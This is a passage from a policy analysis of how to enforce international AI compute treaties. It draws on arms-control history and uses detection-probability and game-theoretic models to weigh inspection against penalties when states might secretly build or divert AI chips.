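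Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two governments argued for six years, and the United States made progress on future arms agreements depend on settling the dispute. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. It lost some credibility and the money it had spent on construction. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout, and Washington never seriously considered leaving it. The two countries signed a major new missile treaty in 1987, while the dispute was still unresolved.

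The response therefore restored the previous situation and added little further penalty, and Iklé expected such responses to deter poorly. Earlier leniency may also have encouraged the violation. The Soviet Union had already built radars up to 400 kilometres inside its borders, and some observers thought that the lack of an American reaction contributed to the choice of Krasnoyarsk, though Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that this is speculation.

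Chayes and Chayes considered Washington's choice reasonable, because one radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a missile defence. But the case weakens their argument about norms. They predicted that breaking a fundamental commitment in the ABM Treaty would provoke hostility "across the board" and damage cooperation for a long time. The reaction to this deliberate but limited breach was much milder.

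Washington could wait because the radar took years to build and satellites could track its progress. A violation that produced a decisive advantage within months would leave much less time for negotiation.

### Accusing a protected state

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives its members an unusually strong inspection right. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has publicly requested one.

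In the inspection game, a credible threat to inspect can deter violations, so an inspection right can be useful even if no one uses it. But some members did cheat. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and in 2020 the convention's investigators concluded in a separate investigation that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine three years earlier. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The United States had also led air strikes in 2017 and 2018 after other chemical attacks, but the Syrian government remained in power until rebels overthrew it in 2024.

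Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron, as Syria had Russia. A government that makes an accusation starts a diplomatic quarrel with the patron as well as the suspect, and may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Enforcement in such cases is weak even before any penalty is considered, because states are unwilling to start the process that would produce proof.

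For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. They also think findings by a neutral inspectorate would be harder to dismiss as political. Among the 33 treaties they studied, however, bilateral agreements almost always relied on the two parties to inspect each other. Automatic inspections would help with detection and attribution, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

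### North Korea

North Korea accepted nuclear inspections in 1992, under pressure that included Japan's refusal to consider economic aid. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium, a bomb material, than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze its plutonium programme in return for energy supplies and better relations. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiations, later said that sanctions had played an important part in persuading North Korea's leaders to accept the deal.

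The freeze lasted eight years. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Nicholas Miller writes that North Korea violated the spirit of the deal by secretly starting to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. By then the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. Washington abandoned the agreement, North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, which became much harsher over the next decade, but North Korea kept its weapons.

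Inspectors had therefore detected the problem about 14 years before the first test, and the failure was in how other governments responded. They delayed the programme with a mixture of threats and rewards, and a military attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could hit South Korea's capital. Ambiguous treaty terms and an inability to comply explain very little of North Korea's conduct, at least after it hid the programme. The freeze was still a real gain, and it came from negotiation as well as pressure.

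Miller also argues that threats deter only if a state believes it can avoid the penalty by complying. In his view, the United States weakened this belief by keeping sanctions on Iraq after it had dismantled its banned weapons, helping to overthrow Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his weapons programme, and reimposing sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement.

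Sanctions on states that comply reduce the incentive to obey, as do fines on innocent factories. A more reliable promise to lift sanctions when states comply could therefore strengthen deterrence without making the sanctions more severe.

### The sanctions that nobody had to impose

When the threat of sanctions deters a state, no sanctions are imposed, so cases like North Korea can make sanctions look less effective than they are. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this deterrent effect in data on countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons more credible. Miller found that the threat then discouraged new weapons programmes in states that depended on the United States for trade or security. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the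 governments that went ahead were mostly isolated and had less to lose.

Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), found that the threat of sanctions could also stop an existing programme when a dependent state, such as Taiwan, had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

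This is the best evidence from treaty history that severity matters, since the same sanctions hurt a dependent state far more than an isolated one. But the timing of the change suggests that certainty matters too. The United States was already powerful enough to hurt its allies in the 1960s, but it became more likely to do so in the 1970s. Suppose nuclear weapons are worth 100 to a government, which would keep them even if sanctioned. The table shows the expected net gain from seeking them.

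| | 5% chance of sanctions | 30% chance of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated state, which would lose 50 | 97.5 | 85 |
| Dependent state, which would lose 500 | 75 | −50 |

Only the dependent state facing credible sanctions expects to lose.

In *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) broadly accept that the threat of sanctions worked but question how much of the change it explains. In the mid-1970s, countries that exported nuclear technology also began to coordinate their controls, which made weapons harder to build, a form of deterrence by denial. The political scientist Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union was cooperating with the United States to stop both sides' allies from getting the bomb, so a state seeking nuclear weapons could expect less Soviet help as well as more American pressure.

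A threat of this kind works only if the violator depends heavily on the enforcer. Most of the states Miller describes as deterred were much weaker than the United States. His findings are weaker evidence on whether one great power could deter another, since the target could better absorb sanctions and could impose its own in return.

### Why rivals limit inspections

If severe penalties are unreliable, treaty parties might try to make detection nearly certain. But Daley summarises an argument by Coe and Jane Vaynman that, between rivals, the access that reassures one state can also show it where the other is vulnerable in a war. This problem is worst when states cannot monitor compliance from outside and when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same buildings.

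In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow disagreed over whether a comprehensive nuclear test ban should allow seven inspections a year or three. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. But the visits would also have given each side opportunities to spy. Daley notes that no technical expert had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

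The difference between three and seven visits a year could still matter. Suppose instruments detected 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Even if detection always led to a penalty, the penalty needed to deter a violation with a gain of 100 would have to exceed 567 with three visits and 186 with seven.

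Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to the state being inspected, and each visit reveals secrets worth 20, so the state will accept at most five visits. If the other side needs seven before it will trust the treaty, they cannot agree, although both would gain from a ban they could verify without exposing secrets.

Becker would advise accepting fewer inspections and threatening a heavier penalty, but that was not promising for two nuclear powers, for the reasons Iklé had given two years earlier. They narrowed the treaty instead. The 1963 agreement banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required intrusive inspections. Downs and colleagues would expect the parties to choose an easier treaty in this situation, because they could not enforce the broader ban.

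Better technology does not automatically solve the problem. Opponents of a comprehensive nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but it was uncertain how well it would work in practice. Daley argues that such doubts can reinforce themselves. A state that fears spying restricts access, its rival, now less sure of what the state is doing, demands more access, and those demands make the state more afraid of spying.

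How much an inspection reveals also depends on what inspectors must examine. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to identify from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and checking which may expose a company's commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. Their buildings and power supplies are visible from outside, but the same chips can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, so inspectors may need much closer access to confirm how the chips are being used.

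## How likely a hidden AI computing programme is to be found in time

No AI compute treaty exists, so there is no record of how often covert programmes, meaning AI development that one party hides from the others, are found. Analysts have instead estimated parts of the problem, such as how large a data centre must be before satellites can detect it and how many chips a state could divert. A few of these figures are measurements, but most are model outputs or guesses.

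### What satellites can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less compute, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

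By one estimate, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment stands out. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's.

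The 10-megawatt figure was measured, but with only one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses don't prove that small facilities can't be detected, because a method that could spot half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The perfect score for large facilities is also weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one.

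Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000. That range is a judgement that no test supports.

Satellites could help to enforce some of the limits in proposed treaties. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban clusters faster than roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. But the same proposals require licences from about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and the MIRI draft requires registration above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest facility that satellites reliably find.

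The gap matters because small clusters can quickly exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass it in about 28 hours, and 1,000 in less than two weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on declarations, chip records and informants. But a government seeking a large advantage would probably need training runs far above 10²⁴ operations. These would take many more chips or much more time, and either would make detection more likely.

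### How many chips could go missing

Counting chips is an alternative to looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The 15.7 million and 20.2 million are estimates from records, but the remaining million is a guess. Many owners have had no reason to declare their chips, so a treaty would probably reduce the number unaccounted for before any search began.

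Chip smuggling offers some evidence from real violations, although of export controls rather than a treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Public evidence from indictments and investigative reporting points to nearly 300,000. That is a little under half of the smuggled compute if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the true total is 1.6 million.

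These shares are only a rough guide to detection under a treaty. The total comes from a model, and American intelligence agencies may know more than the public does. A treaty would add inspectors and a chip register, which should make diversion harder. But an indictment can come long after the chips have reached their destination, so the detected share overstates how much diversion anyone found in time to stop.

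In a supplement to Plan A on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

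The group's median was about 1.5 million, and one branch of its scenario assumes about 500,000. These figures are also model outputs and depend heavily on judgement. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

The estimates describe what a state could divert before the deal starts, so they leave out the chance that someone discovers the programme later. The group thinks a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered later, though it is more confident that better verification technology would eventually expose one. A project that size would also progress slowly compared with declared developers, which in the scenario would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research, 200 times as many. A smaller programme is harder to find, but other states may also have longer to find it.

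### The weakest route

A government that cheats will prefer a method that inspectors are unlikely to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that, for declared work, inspectors must confirm that developers produced their AI models as they claimed and that the models have the required properties. It says they must also confirm that no one is using known data centres for undeclared work, and that no one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

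A violator needs only one of these checks to fail, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres and 30 per cent of those in hidden ones. A government that knows these figures will use a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught, rather than the 62.5 per cent average. Raising the detection rate in declared data centres to 99 per cent would not change its decision.

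Lifland (2026) makes a similar point about limits on AI research within companies in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A company can get round the rules, whatever input they restrict, by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

Several checks on the same route reinforce each other. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If two independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they have a 75 per cent chance. But sensors on declared chips cannot reveal a hidden site. Finding one depends mostly on people and intelligence agencies, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call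 unclear. They class satellite images as a less robust supplement.

The rule has limits, because the route with the lowest chance of detection may also offer the smallest gain. Suppose a hidden data centre is worth 20 to a government, misuse of its declared ones is worth 100, and a government that is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of 50. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected profit from the hidden data centre is 20 − 0.3 × 70, or −1. With a 95 per cent chance, the expected profit from misusing the declared ones is 100 − 0.95 × 150, or −42.5. Neither is worth attempting. If the hidden data centre were worth 40, its expected profit would be 13. The parties therefore need to strengthen detection on the route with the highest expected profit, which is not always the one least likely to be detected. A government may also misjudge which route is weakest, since it cannot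 safely test them.

Cheaters could get more computing power from declared data centres than from secret ones. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log and disclose what they use their chips for. They think the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If the same error applied to 200 million declared H100-equivalents, it would cover 12 million, eight times the AI Futures Project's median estimate for hidden compute. Those chips would be in known buildings, though, so inspectors could check them again.

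The technology for checking a rival state's declared chips is still at an early stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* presents a design that governments could fit to existing hardware, and calls it a working draft for specialists to correct. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

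### From a monthly rate to a chance within the window

None of these estimates shows how quickly anyone would find a covert programme. The other parties can undo the advantage it gives only if they find it within the response window, which runs from the start of a violation until it is too late to respond.

Suppose analysts estimate a detection rate of m per month. In any short period of t months, a programme that is still hidden then has a chance of about mt of being found. If w months are divided into n equal periods, the programme stays hidden through all of them with probability (1 − mw/n)ⁿ. This approaches exp(−mw) as the periods become shorter, so the chance of detection within w months is

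1 − exp(−mw)

If the detection rate is 0.05, or about 5 per cent a month, and the window is six months, mw is 0.3 and the chance of detection is 26 per cent. The table shows the chance for other rates and windows.

| Monthly rate | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 11% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 45% | 70% | 91% | Almost 100% |

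A 95 per cent chance of finding a programme within five years may not deter a government that needs only six months to succeed. At the same monthly detection rate, the chance of finding the programme within six months is 26 per cent, and this is the figure that matters if the government loses nothing from later discovery. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50, the break-even probability was 67 per cent. A risk-neutral government would therefore comply if it faced a 95 per cent risk, but at 26 per cent cheating yields 100 − 0.26 × 150, or 61 on average. Raising the six-month probability to 67 per cent would require a monthly detection rate of about 0.18, more than three times the original rate.

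Confirming a violation and agreeing on a response also take time. If the window is 12 months and these steps take seven, only detection in the first five months helps. At a detection rate of 0.05 a month, the chance of that is 22 per cent, compared with 45 per cent over the full 12 months. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years after satellites found it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action carried out through the verification equipment. This is meant to prevent abuse, but it could add to the delay. The window may also shrink as AI advances (see the next section).

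The monthly rate is a guess, and it is unlikely to stay constant. Moving chips and building a data centre may leave more traces than running it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty tracked all new chips, the parties would need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty began. A high rate in the first months would be more useful than the same average spread over many years.

Some programmes are also easier to find than others. Suppose half have a monthly detection rate of 0.20 and half have a rate of 0.01. Inspectors would find 51 per cent of them in the first year. If analysts assumed that every programme had the same constant rate, they would calculate a monthly rate of 0.06 and expect inspectors to find 97 per cent within five years. The actual figure would be 73 per cent, because about nine in ten of the programmes still hidden after the first year would be the hard-to-find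 kind.

### False alarms and ambiguous findings

The AI Futures Project's range is for diversion without *unambiguous* evidence. American analysts might suspect a violation well within that range but be unable to convince anyone else.

Many signs of a data centre have innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can also draw that much power around the clock. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

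When real violations are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one of 20,000 buildings is a hidden data centre, and a test flags 90 per cent of hidden data centres and 1 per cent of other buildings. It will flag about 200 innocent buildings, so an alarm has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being right. If analysts also require a second, independent test of the same quality, about two innocent buildings remain and the chance rises to 29 per cent. A third such test raises it to 97 per cent. Requiring more tests makes an accusation more credible but lets more violators escape, because all three tests would flag the hidden data centre only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one test.

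*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that uses the electric current flowing into a chip to check whether it is doing the declared work. The monitor caught all 188 test episodes and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a year of continuous use, but a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 5,500. An easy follow-up check might make this tolerable inside a declared data centre, but no government could treat each alarm as a treaty violation. The tests covered only chips that inspectors already monitor, so they don't show how likely inspectors are to find hidden sites.

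The parties are less likely to respond to an ambiguous finding than to clear proof, and response is the last of the three steps that determine effective certainty. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of finding clear proof of a violation within the window and a 40 per cent chance of finding only something the accused government can plausibly deny. If they respond to 80 per cent of clear findings and 10 per cent of ambiguous ones, they have a 60 per cent chance of finding some sign of a violation but only a 20 per cent chance of imposing a penalty (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1).

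More sensors might raise the chance of finding something from 60 to 80 per cent, but if all the additional findings were ambiguous, the chance of a penalty would rise only to 22 per cent. If the parties instead settled half of the ambiguous cases, the chance of a penalty would rise to 34 per cent without any extra detections. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what response should follow detection, so their results cover only part of what a potential violator would consider.

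One way to settle an ambiguous case is to ask for an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures, and that other parties can presume a state that refuses is hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The accuser then does not have to prove what is inside the suspected site.

A refusal to allow an inspection is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent states rarely refuse. After two tests, the building had a 29 per cent chance of being a hidden data centre. If 80 per cent of guilty governments and 10 per cent of innocent ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises that chance to 76 per cent. But an innocent government may also refuse because it fears spying, the problem Daley describes between rivals. If half of innocent governments would refuse for that reason, a refusal raises the chance to only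 39 per cent.

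## Weighing detection against penalties in an AI compute treaty

A 26 per cent chance of finding a covert programme in time might deter one government and not another, depending on what each expects to gain if it cheats successfully and lose if it is caught. Nobody can measure those expectations, but we can model how much they matter.

### A model of a secret breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause like the one in Plan A, in which two countries stop improving their most capable AI. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Either can secretly resume development, which Gan calls a breakout. If the other country finds out within the response window, it resumes too and they race; otherwise, the violator wins control of the technology.

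| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries comply | C = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | T = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | R = 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other breaks out | S = 0.6 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4. Each expects half the value of control, or 2, if both comply or both race. A catastrophe would destroy all this value, and its probability is 10 per cent if both comply, 20 per cent if one breaks out and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Complying is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

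These payoffs are illustrative. Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the results show how the answer depends on the inputs and do not predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

Without monitoring, each country does better by breaking out, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from complying. Now suppose that the other country has a probability q of discovering a breakout in time. The violator then gets 1.0 with probability q and 3.2 otherwise, so breaking out and complying are worth the same when

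q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 = 2.5

This gives q = 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent, the same break-even probability as in the model of a rational offender with a gain of 0.7 and a penalty of 1.5.

At this threshold, a government that breaks out still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. But on average it does no better than if it had complied, and may do worse, because success adds only 0.7 to its payoff while failure subtracts 1.5. Deterrence requires only that cheating bring no gain on average, which is a much weaker condition than cheating usually failing.

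The distinction matters for treaties like MIRI's, whose drafters think even one successful breakout would be a disaster. A 32 per cent chance of detection gives little protection against a government that miscalculates, or that values control more than its rivals realise.

### What the parties will pay for monitoring

Gan assumes a constant monthly rate of discovery, as in the earlier calculation of detection within a window. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so its breakout has to stay hidden for that long to succeed. A 32 per cent chance of discovery within 12 months requires a rate of only 0.032 a month, which means an average wait of 31 months. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 5 per cent would require a rate of 0.25 a month, about eight times as high.

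In Gan's example, both countries would accept enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, but not enough to make it unlikely to succeed. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly detection rate. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, which buys a rate of 0.056. At that rate, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. Deterrence initially costs 0.86, so both accept it. Cutting the breakout's chance of success to 5 per cent would cost 6.7, and both would rather race.

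Deterrence also gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a breakout that starts later has more chips and takes less time. The monitoring system must still have a 32 per cent chance of discovering the breakout, but in fewer months.

| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monthly detection rate needed | Cost to each country |
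|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the countries would then choose to end the agreement. They could keep it until at least month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much. The agreement is also harder to sustain between closer rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

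Gan leaves out some problems that would make a real agreement harder. The model assumes that every finding is true and that monitoring costs money but reveals no military secrets. Even good monitoring does not guarantee compliance in the model, because two governments will both cheat if each expects the other to.

### Changing the prize and the penalty

The break-even formula works for any payoffs. If P is what a violator gets when the other parties catch it and respond in time, the chance of this happening must be at least

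(T − C)/(T − P)

In Gan's example, P is 1.0, the value of a race. The other cases below use the same formula with different values of T and P, keeping C at 2.5. Gan did not calculate them.

| Case | T | P | Chance of a timely penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 3.2 | 1 | 32% |
| Heavier penalty | 3.2 | 0 | 22% |
| Violator loses everything | 3.2 | −0.8 | 18% |
| Violator returns to the treaty with no penalty | 3.2 | 2.5 | 100% |
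| Larger prize | 10 | 1 | 83% |
| Larger prize, violator loses everything | 10 | −0.8 | 69% |

The lowest possible value of P in Gan's scheme is −0.8, for a state that spends 0.8 on development and then loses everything it values. This limits the severity of a penalty, just as a factory owner's wealth limits a fine. With a prize of 10, the required chance is still 69 per cent even when the violator faces total ruin. The row in which the violator simply returns to the treaty is Iklé's case of a response that only restores the previous situation.

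Raising T to 10 while leaving C at 2.5 describes a prize that only a sole winner can have, such as the power to dictate terms to every other state. If control of AI were simply more valuable, complying would be worth more too, because each side keeps half of the control. Under Gan's formulas, a value of control high enough to make T equal 10 would also raise C to 6.3 and R to 3.6, and the required chance would be 57 per cent instead of 83 per cent.

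The formula gives the chance that a penalty follows a violation, so the parties need more detection if they do not always respond. If they respond to half of the violations they find in time, they must find 64 per cent of all violations in time to reach the 32 per cent in Gan's example. With a prize of 10 and P at 1, they would have to find 167 per cent, which is impossible.

A government's beliefs about the danger of AI can matter more than any penalty in the table. Gan assumes that governments see a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe after a breakout by one country. If they put it at 30 per cent, T falls to 2.7 and the required chance of a penalty falls to 12 per cent. At 34 per cent or more, a successful breakout is worth no more than complying, so deterrence requires no monitoring.

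The same arithmetic applies to the AI Futures Project's estimate that, in its scenario, a covert project has less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The group concludes that the attempt would not be worth making. With C at 2.5, P at 1 and a 10 per cent chance of success, that is true only if winning is worth less than 16. A reader of the group's blog objected that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would also get that benefit by complying. Adding the same amount to T, C and P leaves the break-even probability unchanged, so the delay is a reason to sign the treaty but not an additional reason to cheat.

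### Penalties that nobody can collect

Timely detection denies the violator the prize and triggers the penalty. A heavier penalty only adds to the punishment, and only if someone detects the violation. In Gan's example, by the ratio derived for a rational offender, a one per cent increase in certainty deters about 1.5 times as much as a one per cent increase in the penalty. With a prize of 10, it deters six times as much.

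A state that has already won may also be too strong to punish. Unlike a factory owner who cannot afford a fine, it would have plenty to lose, but nobody could enforce a penalty against it. It could ignore sanctions or threaten whoever imposed them.

The hypothetical programme from the previous section has a 26 per cent chance of being discovered within six months and a 95 per cent chance within five years. If other states could punish it fully and take away its advantage at any time in those five years, the relevant chance would be 95 per cent, which is enough to deter a government even from a prize of 10. If they could do so only in the first six months, it would be 26 per cent, which is too low even for Gan's prize of 3.2. A heavier penalty within the six months could deter a government from the smaller prize, since P = 0 requires only a 22 per cent chance of discovery, but no penalty would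 be enough for the larger one.

It is uncertain how quickly a violator would get beyond punishment. In Gan's model, overtaking the paused leader counts as decisive, but the follower later loses its lead. The leader is the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6, even if it waits until the scheduled end of a 36-month pause. If that milestone is what matters, late detection could still lead to an effective response.

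Others expect much less time. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, the research organisation Forethought considers what would happen if Plan A collapsed after years of chip production. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

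If the response window in Gan's example were two weeks instead of a year, the monthly detection rate would have to be 26 times as high to deter the same violation. If the window closed before anyone had confirmed the violation, no plausible increase in the penalty could compensate.

### The penalties in MIRI's draft and Plan A

Both proposals nevertheless rely on severe threats. Under MIRI's draft treaty, set out by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions,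 or recommend stronger measures to stop the project.

MIRI has written that these measures could extend to destroying AI infrastructure. It imagines leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone and who tell other states to accept monitoring or lose their data centres. It figuratively calls this "verification at gunpoint", meaning that the stakes are obvious to everyone.

This threat can improve detection even if it is never used to punish a breakout, because a state that expects to lose its data centres if it refuses inspectors has a strong reason to admit them. A severe penalty for refusing inspections can therefore make other violations more likely to be detected.

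Plan A goes further by deliberately making each side vulnerable. The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If China detects an American violation, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China.

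Destroying a violator's computers punishes it by taking away expensive equipment and, if done early enough, also deprives it of the means to finish its project. This preventive effect is the best argument for the severe measures in both proposals, but it depends on early detection just as much as a milder response would.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

In Gan's model, the threat against a violator is that the other country will resume development. The threat is credible because carrying it out is in that country's interest, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6.

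Heavier penalties can lack this advantage. Suppose the injured country could add trade sanctions that lowered the violator's payoff by 1 and its own by 0.3. These would reduce P to zero and the required chance of a penalty to 22 per cent. But after a violation, the injured country would get 1.0 by resuming development alone and only 0.7 by adding sanctions, so it might not impose them. A threat to stop selling chips is more believable, since doing so also slows the violator's programme. A threat of war is less believable, because if war left both sides with −0.8, the injured country would do better to accept defeat and get 0.6.

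Mutual destruction of data centres raises a similar doubt. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. In Plan A, the injured side has to attack first, knowing that it will probably lose its own data centres in return. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation would therefore discourage China from punishing an American violation. China might also end up relatively weaker, because each country keeps some older chips in storage at home, mostly in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Destroying the rest would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth.

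By then, to stop a violator from rebuilding, its rival would have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry as well as computers. Forethought thinks that industry would make up most of the physical economy. Presidents change, voters may lose interest in the pause, and companies would lobby hard against such losses. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the penalty.

Greater fear of AI makes the threat to resume development less credible and the threat to destroy data centres more credible. Gan also ran the model with the catastrophe risks implied by its scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The injured country would then rather let the violator win than race, so its threat to resume development is not credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, the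 agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. The threat to destroy data centres is credible only if leaders are very afraid. A treaty that relied on both threats would have one that worked in each case.

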